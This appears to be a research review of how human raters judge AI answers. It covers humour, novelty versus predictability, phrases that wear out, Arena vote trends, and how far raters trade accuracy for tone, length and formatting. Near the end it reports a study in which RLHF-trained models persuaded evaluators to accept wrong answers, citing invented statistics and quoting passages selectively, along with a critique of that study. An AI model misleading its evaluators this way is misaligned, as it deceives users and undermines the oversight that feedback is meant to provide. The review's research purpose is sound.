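With 20 raters and an alpha of 0.12, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.73 for their average rating. The average is therefore fairly reproducible, although any one rater's opinion is a poor predictor of the others'. Preference datasets usually record one person's choice for each pair. A single label that favours a joke mostly reflects that person's taste, but a reward model trained on thousands of such labels can still learn what the average rater finds funny.

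The average also depends on the audience. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, trained models to predict which of two jokes people preferred. A model trained on Reddit votes was right 83% of the time on other Reddit jokes, but only 52% on choices by paid assessors and 51% on votes from a site for comparing machine-written jokes. A model trained on the paid assessors' choices predicted Reddit votes correctly 72% of the time, so the audiences must share some tastes. Reddit votes also reflect when people posted a joke and how many others saw it, and the Reddit model may have learned those patterns instead of humour. The jokes also differed between the three sources, so audience can't account for all of the gap.

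Language models are poor substitutes for people in judging humour. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of ten cards. The models picked the same card as the human player 13% to 18% of the time. Always picking the most popular card would have matched the human player 19% of the time, and picking at random 10%. The models agreed with one another more often, in 21% to 45% of rounds, and most of them chose bodily and sexual humour more often than people did.

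This matters for the studies of preference labels, which used language models to detect humour. Detecting that an answer contains a joke is the easier task, and the two judges in *VibeCheck* agreed on it reasonably well. But neither study measured whether the joke was good. Suppose that half the jokes on Reddit are good and win 65% of the time, while the other half are bad and win 38%. The average is 51.5%, which is the +3 points that Movva and colleagues found. An analyst would see almost no effect of humour, even though joke quality had decided many of the votes.

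## Do raters prefer surprising answers or familiar ones?

One study found that annotators favour answers made of predictable text, while another found that professional writers favour passages with more original expressions. Both findings could be right, because the studies measured different things in different kinds of writing. Both studies examine novelty directly, but they are correlational, and each uses a language model to assess how novel a text is. There is much less evidence on whether people tire of a striking answer after seeing it many times.

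### Evidence that raters favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that typicality bias runs through preference data in general. (This is a different team from the one that studied lists and emojis.) They suppose that raters choose as if each answer had the score

reward = true usefulness + α × log(original probability)

The original probability is the one that a base model, trained only to predict text, assigns to the answer. If α is positive, raters favor a predictable answer over an equally useful but less predictable one.

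To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer's separate scores for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness scores, and counted the answer with the higher helpfulness score as the winner. They then computed the average log-probability of each answer's tokens under two base models. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the team used all 28,283 available pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

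These figures imply a moderate effect. Raters should prefer an answer about 59% of the time when its tokens are typically about 1.8 times as probable as the other answer's, a difference of one standard deviation.

Answers with equal correctness scores can still differ in length and coherence. Words tend to become easier to predict as a text goes on, so a long answer may have a higher average probability than a short one, and raters like long answers anyway. Zhang and colleagues report no control for length. Predictable answers may also be more coherent. Adding HelpSteer's verbosity and coherence scores to the regression would show how much of α remains.

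The team also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the pairs were not matched on correctness and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets.

### How training could magnify the bias

The formula for the trained model in the first section was

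new probability = original probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Zhang and colleagues put their own expression for the reward into it. The typicality part becomes exp(α × log(original probability)/β), which is the original probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying that by the original probability gives

new probability = (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness/β) / Z

When answers are equally useful, the usefulness factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes how often each appears. Any power above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Researchers call the extreme case *mode collapse*, where a model gives the same few answers repeatedly.

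Suppose a base model knows three equally funny jokes about coffee and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.57, training would change the shares as follows:

| | Power | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| β = 1 | 1.57 | 59.3% | 26.6% | 14.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 2.14 | 67.8% | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| β = 0.1 | 6.70 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

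Joke C would have to be funnier than joke A by 0.52 logits to win half of their comparisons. Raters with no typicality bias would prefer a joke with that advantage 63% of the time.

The last row of the table overstates what the data support. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but their derivation uses the total log-probability of the answer. For answers of equal length, correcting this means dividing α by the number of tokens. If each joke is 20 tokens long, the power at β = 0.1 is about 1.29 instead of 6.7, and the shares become 54.7%, 28.4% and 16.9%. For answers of 200 tokens, the power is 1.03.

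So the argument gives the direction of the effect, but the bias measured in HelpSteer looks too weak to explain severe repetition by itself. In one of the team's examples of such repetition, a model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same pun each time, about a flat tyre and a fork in the road. When the team asked for five jokes along with their probabilities, it got five different ones, so the model could still produce alternatives.

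Other stages of training can also narrow a model's writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through fine-tuning on example answers to training on preference labels. The models wrote short stories at each stage, and a base model from the other family was used to measure how predictable the stories were. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token than its base model's after fine-tuning, and 24.0% less surprising after preference training. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this measure, the whole change came before either family was trained on preference labels, although the example answers may have come from models that had already been trained on such labels.

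*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three versions of Olmo 3, another open model, and finds that the same training method preserves more or less variety depending on the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out too varied. A model's repetitiveness is therefore poor evidence that its raters preferred familiar text.

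### Evidence that readers favour novelty

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, began by paying 26 professional writers to closely read short passages of fiction, half from the New Yorker and half by language models. The writers judged whether individual expressions made sense by themselves, fitted their context, and were novel, meaning unusual, surprising or otherwise original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. The writers produced 8,618 such judgements.

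The team then gave GPT-5 a few examples and had it find the novel expressions in other texts. Each text's novelty score was the number of novel expressions divided by the number of words. To test whether readers preferred higher-scoring texts, the team used a collection in which three expert writers had compared pairs of imitations of famous authors, one by a trained human writer and the other by a language model.

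The more novel passage tended to win, with an odds ratio of 1.88 (p = 0.014). If two passages were otherwise equally likely to win, a one-unit increase in the difference between their novelty scores would raise the more novel one's chance to 65%. The unit is probably one standard deviation. The standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 1.1 to 3.1, so the effect could be slight or large.

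Every comparison paired a human passage with one from a language model, which makes the result hard to interpret. The human writers may have used more original expressions and also written better dialogue or more believable characters. If the experts chose the human passages for those other qualities, the novelty score would still have predicted their choices.

A test on Arena votes avoids that problem because language models wrote both answers. Saakyan and colleagues analyzed 450 creative writing comparisons between popular models, controlling for the models' overall strength. The odds ratio for novelty was 1.24 (p = 0.054), which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 55%. The 95% interval runs from just under 1.0 to about 1.5, so the votes are compatible with a modest preference for novelty or none.

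Arena voters also tended to reject answers with more expressions that GPT-5 marked as out of place (odds ratio 0.77, p = 0.020). But GPT-5 was poor at identifying the expressions that professional writers considered out of place, so it is unclear what the voters disliked.

### Why predictability is a weak stand-in for novelty

Zhang and colleagues measured how probable an answer is to a language model, whereas novelty is how unexpected it is to a reader. A fact that is new to a reader can be predictable to a model trained on many textbooks that contain it. A spelling mistake also makes an answer less probable without telling the reader anything new.

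Saakyan and colleagues tested a related measure against their writers' judgements. It uses how often each word follows the words before it in a body of text containing trillions of words, and treats rare sequences as novel. An expression one standard deviation rarer had about twice the odds of being judged creative, but the writers judged about 91% of the expressions in the rarest quarter not to be creative. Creative expressions were uncommon overall, since the writers called an expression novel in only 7% of all judgements, but the measure clearly reflects much besides creativity.

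It also misses creative phrases made of common words. The writers admired "Even when you're here, you're not here" as a description of emotional distance, though the word sequence is very ordinary. They rejected GPT-5's much rarer phrase about a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs" because it did not fit its context.

Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, compared people's novelty ratings of 15,155 metaphorical words with each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability under a language model. With the smallest version of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.42, so surprisal accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings. The correlation was lower, at 0.31, with Llama 3 8B, a larger model that predicts text better. This pattern reversed on artificial sentences written for experiments.

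Measuring novelty by meaning can give very different results from measuring it by wording. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) searched a model's entire training text for the passages closest in meaning to its output, so that a paraphrase wouldn't count as new just because its wording was. By their measure, fine-tuning small models to follow instructions made their output more novel, whereas Nik Khah and Bahreini found that fine-tuning made stories more predictable. The models and tasks differed, but both results can be true because a model can say less familiar things in more familiar language. Davydov and colleagues also warn that nonsense looks novel by their measure because nothing in the training text resembles it, so they kept only correct answers when comparing types of task.

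Quality is the hardest thing to hold constant. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get pairs of equally good stories from the same model that differed in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make the story less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, did lower predictability, but it also made some stories incoherent. One mentioned a river on a map and then said the river had not existed for centuries. Choosing the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories caused similar problems.

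The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six pairs. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, compared with one of the eight more predictable stories. Eight pairs are far too few to establish a general preference, and the researchers had chosen four of them for their wide gaps. But the exercise suggests that HelpSteer annotators who appear to reward familiar text may instead be avoiding incoherent answers.

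### How both findings could hold

An answer's average surprisal is a poor measure of how surprising its most memorable phrase is. If a striking phrase replaces six ordinary tokens in a 300-token answer, and each new token has a surprisal of 8 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.12. With an α of 0.57, that lowers the answer's log-odds of beating an otherwise equal rival by 0.07, which reduces its chance of winning from 50% to 48%. A rater's slight enjoyment of the phrase would be enough to offset this.

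Raters could favour predictable prose in general and still reward a few original expressions within it. A good joke, for example, often has several plain sentences before an unexpected last line. This pattern of preferences would also fit the theories discussed earlier, that people enjoy what is easy to process or that they like moderate novelty more than either extreme.

The kind of request probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues used questions and tasks typical of what people ask an assistant, where an unusual answer is often awkward or mistaken. Saakyan and colleagues used creative writing, where originality is expected. Even people who ask for ideas may want conventional ones. Movva and colleagues found a seven-point penalty for unconventional suggestions in Community Alignment.

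The readers also differed. A professional writer has read many more stories than most annotators and may be quicker to recognise a stock image. It is uncertain whether this explains the gap between the experts' odds ratio of 1.88 and the Arena voters' 1.24, because the two intervals overlap and the texts were different.

Varying content and wording separately, as suggested earlier, would help tell these explanations apart. For a question about saving money, writers could prepare a standard tip and a little-known one, each in both plain and inventive language. Independent readers could then check that all four answers were equally sound.

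### Do model judges share the taste?

Language models now supply many preference labels, so a model judge's bias toward predictable writing would affect training even if people had no such bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training creates this bias. They had each version of OLMo-2 and Zephyr compare 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family, with each pair shown in both orders. They then measured how strongly each version's choices followed predictability when length was held equal.

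When the judges were asked which story was better, training barely moved them towards predictable writing. By the best estimates, no trained judge was even one percentage point more likely than its base version to choose the more predictable story. The data are consistent with increases of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The judges did change in other ways. For example, Zephyr's preference for longer stories grew.

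The study covered small models and ten story prompts, and each pair contained stories from two stages of training. The results might therefore not distinguish a judge that disliked predictable writing from one that liked stories from later stages. They also don't show whether human raters have a typicality bias. They do suggest that a model can start to write more predictably without starting to prefer predictable writing as a judge.

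The researchers tested whether each model judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. Every version passed when asked which text was better, but every trained version failed when asked which was "more creative". One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, possibly because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". A developer who uses a small model to reward creativity could therefore reward scrambled text, though larger models may do better.

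### What a single comparison cannot show

A rater usually sees a joke or a striking image only once. If the rater prefers the response that contains it, training makes the model use it more often, and users then see it in many conversations. They may come to enjoy it less or find it annoying, but the preference label records only the rater's first reaction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a playful opening adds 0.5 logits to an answer the first time someone reads it, and that each further encounter takes away 0.1:

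value on the *n*th encounter = 0.5 − 0.1 × (*n* − 1)

In a first comparison, an answer with a playful opening beats an otherwise equal one 62% of the time. By the sixth encounter the opening makes no difference, and by the eleventh the playful answer wins 38% of the time. Over the first 20 encounters, the opening's average value is −0.45. Training on first impressions would make the opening more common, even though regular users would be better off without it overall.

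Every label in this example is sincere and correctly describes a first encounter, so the result doesn't depend on careless or frivolous raters. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise.

Even annotators who judge hundreds of answers can find a habit fresh, because they label answers written before training has amplified it. An opening that appears in one answer in 200 will still seem new to someone who has read 100 answers. The reward model then scores each answer separately, with no record of what the user has already read, so a joke about a flat tyre would score as well the fifth time as the first.

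Typicality bias and the repetition problem both make models repetitive. Raters with typicality bias prefer familiar answers, whereas in the repetition problem they prefer answers that seem new, which the model then learns to repeat until they no longer do.

### Words and phrases that wear out

The best-known candidates are single words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model continue the same scientific abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, compared with 51 times for the version trained on preferences and instructions.

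To test whether raters could be responsible, the researchers prepared 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. In each pair, one abstract had many of the words that the trained version favoured and the other had few. They recruited people in Africa and Southeast Asia because developers often hire annotators in the Global South. After exclusions for inattention and haste, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% went to the abstracts with more of these words.

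A preference that small could still matter, since at β = 0.1 it would make the trained model choose such an abstract 2.6 times as often as an equally probable alternative. But the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made many. Their second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, and implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts the 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which could easily be chance. The very small p-value they report for this analysis comes from comparing the share with zero instead of 50%.

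One result from Juzek and Ward suggests that readers tire of overused words. In pairs where the abstract with more overused words contained "nuanced", people chose that abstract 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to readers, as "delve" had already begun to do. The comparison was unplanned, and Juzek and Ward say that confirming this explanation would take more data.

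Whole constructions can become tiresome too. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the figure in which a writer denies one description to assert another, as in "this is not a setback but a beginning". According to the paper, human feedback is probably the decisive reason language models overuse this figure. The paper presents this as an inference, since its measurements don't compare models before and after preference training. The goblin metaphors that spread through OpenAI's models, described in a later section, are a better-documented case.

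### Do votes change as people gain experience?

Researchers can use Arena's records to look for changes in taste over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same throughout. Any change in how people voted on a given pair therefore had to come from the voters, their prompts or the way the site served the models.

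The share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The trend persisted when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty and language of the prompts, and when they looked only at the periods between changes to the site.

Returning voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who started voting later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests they had formed their standards elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, so the change seems to have been gradual.

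These results show that people can become less satisfied with the same models. Because the records contain no text, they can't show whether voters had tired of jokes or striking phrases. Voters may instead have come to expect more accurate or more capable answers as better models appeared.

The choice between two answers was much more stable. Among voters who picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share did not change over more than seven months (95% interval for the change: −1.9 to +1.9 points). The stronger model was probably often the newer one, so this is some evidence against a large advantage that fades as voters get used to a new model's style. But half of the votes came from pairs that the site had tested for about two months or less, which may be too short for voters to tire of a style.

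The stronger model's share fell during the first months of the records and was at one time 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. Novelty could have given the best early models a temporary lead. But the early votes were few and covered a small set of models, and the share later recovered part of the loss.

To test directly whether voters favour models that have just been released, an analyst could compare each model's win rate against the same unchanged opponents in its first and sixth months, and check whether the rate fell more for models with more humorous or expressive answers. Voters learn the models' names only after voting, so publicity should have little influence, although some voters may recognise a new model by its style.

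Even that test would miss habits that all the leading models share. If both answers open with the same overused compliment, it annoys the voter equally in each and doesn't affect the choice between them. Arena voters can reject both answers, but a dataset that records only the winner won't show that the compliment annoyed them.

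## How much accuracy will raters give up for style?

Arena voters seem to give up very little accuracy for a cheerful tone, but quite a lot for a longer answer. The best estimate comes from Fradkin and colleagues, who analysed accuracy, length, formatting and tone together in 128,317 votes. Their evidence is correlational, and it covers positive and negative tone but not humour or novelty.

### Putting accuracy and style on one scale

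Fradkin and colleagues had a language model, GLM 5.2, score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. They told it to ignore style, length, tone and helpfulness. A 10 means every checkable claim is correct, a 6 or 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means the answer is fundamentally wrong or made up. When a creative prompt left nothing to check, GLM scored the answer on its consistency and how well it followed the prompt's instructions. The average score was 7.5, and 40% of answers got a 10.

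The thirteen style features cover length, two kinds of list, headers, bold text, tables, emojis, links, readability, positive and negative tone, and assertive and tentative wording. Leaving out a tiny effect of the answer's position on the screen, the formula for an answer's utility in logits is

utility = style + model − *w* × loss(accuracy score) + chance

The style term adds up the thirteen features, each multiplied by how much the voter likes it. The model term is a constant for each of the 105 language models and captures whatever else makes that model's answers popular. The constant therefore includes the effect of a consistently cheerful tone, as it does in Arena's own regression.

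The loss is how much worse an answer is than one with a perfect score. Each step down the scale can add a different amount to the loss, but a lower score can never reduce it. The weight *w* is how much the voter cares about accuracy. It averages 1 and can't be negative. *w* and the tastes for style can vary between voters and between prompts. The voter picks the answer with the higher utility, or rejects both if neither is good enough.

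### What a point of accuracy is worth

The losses below are for a voter with average tastes and an average prompt. The last column shows how often a perfect answer would beat one with the lower score, if both had the same style and came from the same model:

| Accuracy score | Loss compared with a 10 (logits) | Perfect answer wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 8 | 0.24 | 56% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
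| 6 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 87% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 0 | 5.2 | 99% |

Accuracy has a larger effect than any style feature, but mainly at the bottom of the scale. Voters usually reject a badly wrong answer but care little about minor errors. A drop in accuracy from 10 to 6 reduces an answer's chance of winning less than a drop from 4 to 3. An answer scored 7 wins 73% of the time against one scored 3, whereas a perfect answer beats a 7 only 57% of the time.

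The same units show what each style feature can buy:

| Change in style | Effect (logits) | Win rate, all else equal | Fall in accuracy that would cancel it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive instead of neutral tone | 0.04 | 51% | A third of the step from 10 to 9 |
| At least one emoji | 0.10 | 52% | Most of the step from 10 to 9 |
| A table | 0.16 | 54% | Slightly more than the step from 10 to 9 |
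| One standard deviation longer | 0.39 | 60% | Almost from 10 to 6 |

The 95% interval for positive tone runs from about 0 to 0.08, so even at the top of that range a cheerful tone is worth less than one point of accuracy. The formula holds constant GLM's accuracy rating but not the voter's own judgment of accuracy, so the estimate includes any tendency of voters to believe a cheerful answer more readily. LMArena's sentiment control, which had no term for accuracy, implied a slightly larger effect for very positive answers.

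Fradkin and colleagues measured length on a logarithmic scale. A tenth of the answers had at most 81 tokens, and another tenth had at least 1,700. If the logarithms are roughly normally distributed, an answer one standard deviation longer has about 3.3 times as many tokens. Doubling the length would add about 0.23 logits, enough to cancel a fall from 10 to 8.

If a flawed answer with a score of 7 competed with a plain, perfect one, a cheerful tone and an emoji would raise the flawed answer's chance of winning from 43% to 46%. Also making it 3.3 times as long would raise its chance to 56%. The formula has no term for completeness, so the apparent preference for length is probably due in part to the extra information in longer answers.

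### The price depends on the prompt

Fradkin and colleagues summarised each prompt with three scores, based on which features tended to distinguish winning answers from losing ones on similar prompts. A prompt scores high on the first if its winning answers tend to be long and full of lists, bold text, tables and links. When this score is one standard deviation higher, raters penalise every inaccuracy 42% less, and they value extra length more and a positive tone slightly more.

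Combining these estimates gives quite different exchange rates for different prompts:

| First prompt score | Cost of falling from 10 to 9 | Value of a positive tone | Value of one standard deviation of length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One standard deviation below average | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

For prompts in the bottom row, a cheerful tone almost makes up for losing one point of accuracy, and the extra length more than makes up for a drop in accuracy from 10 to 4. For prompts in the top row, a cheerful tone makes up for almost no loss of accuracy, and the same extra length makes up for only one point. The pattern for length is more reliable, because the figures for tone come from small coefficients with sizeable errors.

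These results don't show why voters are more tolerant of errors on some prompts. People who want a long, structured overview may care less about each detail. But long answers also contain more claims to check, so voters may miss more of the errors.

### Why the average voter can mislead

Voters differ widely in their taste for emoji. Adding one raises an answer's log-odds of winning by only 0.10 on average, but the standard deviation across voters is 0.99, and an estimated 46% of voters would rather have the answer without the emoji. An emoji raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 75% with a voter whose taste for emoji is one standard deviation above average, and lowers it from 50% to 29% with a voter one standard deviation below.

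If these voters care about accuracy as much as the average voter, the emoji matters more to them than a fall in accuracy from 10 to 4. The enthusiast would usually choose a seriously flawed answer with an emoji over a perfect one without it, and the other voter would usually choose the flawed answer if only the perfect one had an emoji. When a leaderboard combines their votes, the emoji appears to have almost no effect. Voters are also split on tables. An answer with a table wins 54% of the time for a voter with average tastes, but 42% of voters would prefer the answer without it.

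Raters may also disagree about positive tone. The estimated spread in their preferences is only 0.05 logits, but its standard error is 0.18, so the votes are compatible with either near-unanimity or substantial disagreement. When Fradkin and colleagues tested their method on simulated votes, it often failed to recover spreads this small.

Voters also differ in how much weight they give to accuracy. In the main analysis, 16% give it none. For the quarter of voters who care least about accuracy, a drop in accuracy from 10 to 3 lowers an answer's log-odds of being chosen by at most about 0.39, the same amount that one standard deviation of extra length adds on average. A model that allows negative weights fits the data about equally well, and in that model 10% of voters mildly prefer the less accurate answer.

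A version of the analysis that divides voters into three groups fits the data better than the main one. The largest group, 48% of voters, gives accuracy about a fifth of the average weight. Another 35% give it almost none, and the remaining 17% give it 5.3 times the average. Multiplying each group's size by its weight shows that the smallest group accounts for about 90% of the total. If this version is right, accuracy hardly affects most votes, and its measured effect comes mostly from that group.

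The other voters may still care about accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues treat each vote as coming from a different person, so someone who cares about accuracy in a tax question but not in a limerick would look like two people with different tastes. A vote for the more accurate answer would also seem to ignore accuracy if GLM had misjudged the answers.

A developer who knows a user's tastes could cater to them without making answers less accurate. Fradkin and colleagues turned the strongest style preferences of 100 simulated users into short instructions, such as a request for tables, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 100 prompts with and without them. Their formula predicts that the intended user would choose the personalised answer 68% of the time, compared with 49% for a user with average tastes. Nearly all of the gain came from links, emojis, tables and length, and changes in accuracy contributed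 little. However, no one voted on these answers. Links alone accounted for 42% of the gain, and the formula adds the value of a link whether or not it works.

### Mistakes by the accuracy judge

The second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, usually agreed with GLM about very good answers. Of the answers that GLM scored from 7 to 10, Opus also scored 91% in that range, but it scored only 46% of GLM's 4-to-6 answers from 4 to 6. When both judges rated one answer in a vote as more accurate than the other, they chose the same answer 84% of the time.

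Random mistakes in GLM's accuracy scores make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. When GLM gave the two answers different scores, the higher-scoring answer won 58% of the time. If GLM had ranked the answers in the wrong order in 16% of these votes, and those mistakes were unrelated to the voters' choices, the truly more accurate answer would have won about 62% of the time. Such mistakes are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the measured preference for accuracy is weak. They could matter more at the top of the scale, where GLM had to tell a 7 from a 10.

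Mistakes that the judge shares with voters would have the opposite effect. If GLM and the voters both miss a falsehood in a polished answer, GLM gives the answer a high score, and a vote for it counts as a vote for accuracy. The study would then underestimate how much accuracy voters had given up. Fradkin and colleagues found no significant link between disagreement among the judges and an answer's length, tables or emojis. This is somewhat reassuring, but both judges are language models and may misjudge the same answers. Human experts with time to check the facts would provide a better test.

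The votes date from June to August 2024 and from April to July 2025. Fradkin and colleagues point out that the latest models are much better than those in their sample. If obvious errors become rare, more pairs will consist of two answers that score 9 or 10 for accuracy, and accuracy will make little difference to the choice between them. Style could then decide more votes even if voters' tastes stayed the same. In roughly four in ten of the existing votes that didn't reject both answers, the two had the same accuracy score. Current models may also make subtler mistakes, which voters would find harder to spot.

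### Do other analyses agree?

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) applied a similar formula to Arena votes from the same two periods. In place of an accuracy score for each answer, it used each model's average result on seven standard tests, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten points added 0.34 logits to an answer's utility and a positive tone added 0.05, so a positive tone had the same effect as about 1.6 points. Models at the time ranged from 8 to 73.

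Both studies find a small average effect of cheerfulness, though Caoui's estimate was 0.19 when average tastes were held fixed across prompts. They differ on how much this taste varies among voters. Caoui puts the standard deviation of the taste for positive tone at 0.43 logits, which implies that about 45% of voters prefer a neutral answer. This would fit the *HUMT DUMT* experiment, in which some raters found a model engaging and others found it too friendly.

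Their results for negative tone also conflict. Caoui found a penalty of 0.34 logits in one version and 0.03 in another, while Fradkin and colleagues found none. One possible reason is that dismissive answers are wrong more often, so much of the penalty disappears once the formula includes accuracy. But only about 2% of answers have a negative tone, and the two studies used different classifiers.

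Caoui also warns that length is probably a proxy for completeness and accuracy. This affects Caoui's estimates of how much users gained as models improved between July 2024 and July 2025. Better test performance and related abilities account for 61% of the gain for an average user and 71% for coding. Tone, readability and formatting account for 44% to 47% of the gain for practical guidance, but those figures count length as style.

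Findeis and colleagues used a simpler measure they call strength, which is the agreement between votes and a trait (Cohen's kappa) multiplied by the share of pairs in which the answers differ in that trait. On Arena, strength was 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for verbosity, 0.11 for factual correctness and 0.10 for confident statements. At first sight, voters seem to care more about formatting than about facts.

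The win rates reported earlier, however, suggest that voters follow correctness more closely than verbosity when the answers differ in correctness, though verbosity can influence many more votes. The more correct answer won 68% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.36. A strength of 0.11 therefore implies that the judging model saw a difference in correctness in about three in ten pairs. The more verbose answer won only 58% of the time, but one answer was more verbose in nearly every pair. Preferences for correctness, confidence and verbosity were similar in PRISM.

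In MultiPref, experts preferred verbose answers less strongly than other annotators did. The strength of this preference was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert choices, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert choices and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's choices. Experts also responded slightly less to structured formatting. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb. The gap is modest, and it doesn't show that experts gave more weight to accuracy. No measure of emotional tone was among the five traits on which the annotators differed most, so any difference on those measures was at most 0.06.

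### Do raters miss errors or not mind them?

Votes can be used to estimate how much accuracy raters trade for style, but they don't show whether a rater knowingly accepted an error or never noticed it. Several experiments suggest that many raters don't notice.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, while another group marked specific errors. Refusals lowered the quality ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Raters also had trouble judging facts separately from an answer's other qualities. When the researchers showed an answer that belonged to a different prompt, crowdworkers were more likely to mark it as factually wrong, although its claims were no less true, which is consistent with the affect heuristic.

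Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone of the answers by instructing models to be either authoritative or cautious, and checked a sample of the facts on their own. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more of them in assertive answers. The cautious answers contained fewer errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. Across all the answers, the correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68. The experiment did not vary accuracy independently of tone, so it can't show how much accuracy raters will give up for an assertive tone.

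The Arena studies seem to contradict this, though their labels may explain much of the difference. Fradkin and colleagues found that assertive wording lost 0.05 logits compared with neutral wording, while tentative wording lost 0.10. Caoui, whose categories are similar, counts directive phrases such as "You should do X" as assertive and plain description as neutral. A plain statement of fact would therefore be neutral in those studies, but may well have seemed confident to the crowdworkers. These results all fit the idea that raters dislike hedging more than they like being told what to do.

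In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true and explain its reasoning. The assertiveness that people perceived in the explanations was only weakly related to the model's internal certainty. Raters who treat confident wording as a sign of accuracy will therefore often be misled, even if they don't value confidence for its own sake.

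Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to catch. They trained small models this way and asked people to judge whether the answers were correct. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a roughly 5,000-token passage, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a computer program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

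Training made the answers more convincing but barely more accurate. With a reward model based on Arena votes, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model built for the reading task, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In some of its arguments, the trained model cited invented statistics or quoted the passage selectively.

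Later work casts doubt on these figures. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no support for the original claims. In the full version of their critique, they do not dispute the general argument that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

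The increases are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. The human judgements still show that people who are paid to be right can find some wrong answers much more convincing than others when time is short. These evaluators had no reason to reward an entertaining answer, so their mistakes came from missing errors rather than from a taste for style.

### A critic's count of bad votes

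Surge AI says it examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, though the company sells human rating work and so has an interest in discrediting free public votes. In one of its examples, the voter did reward a clear error. The winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, but the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117.

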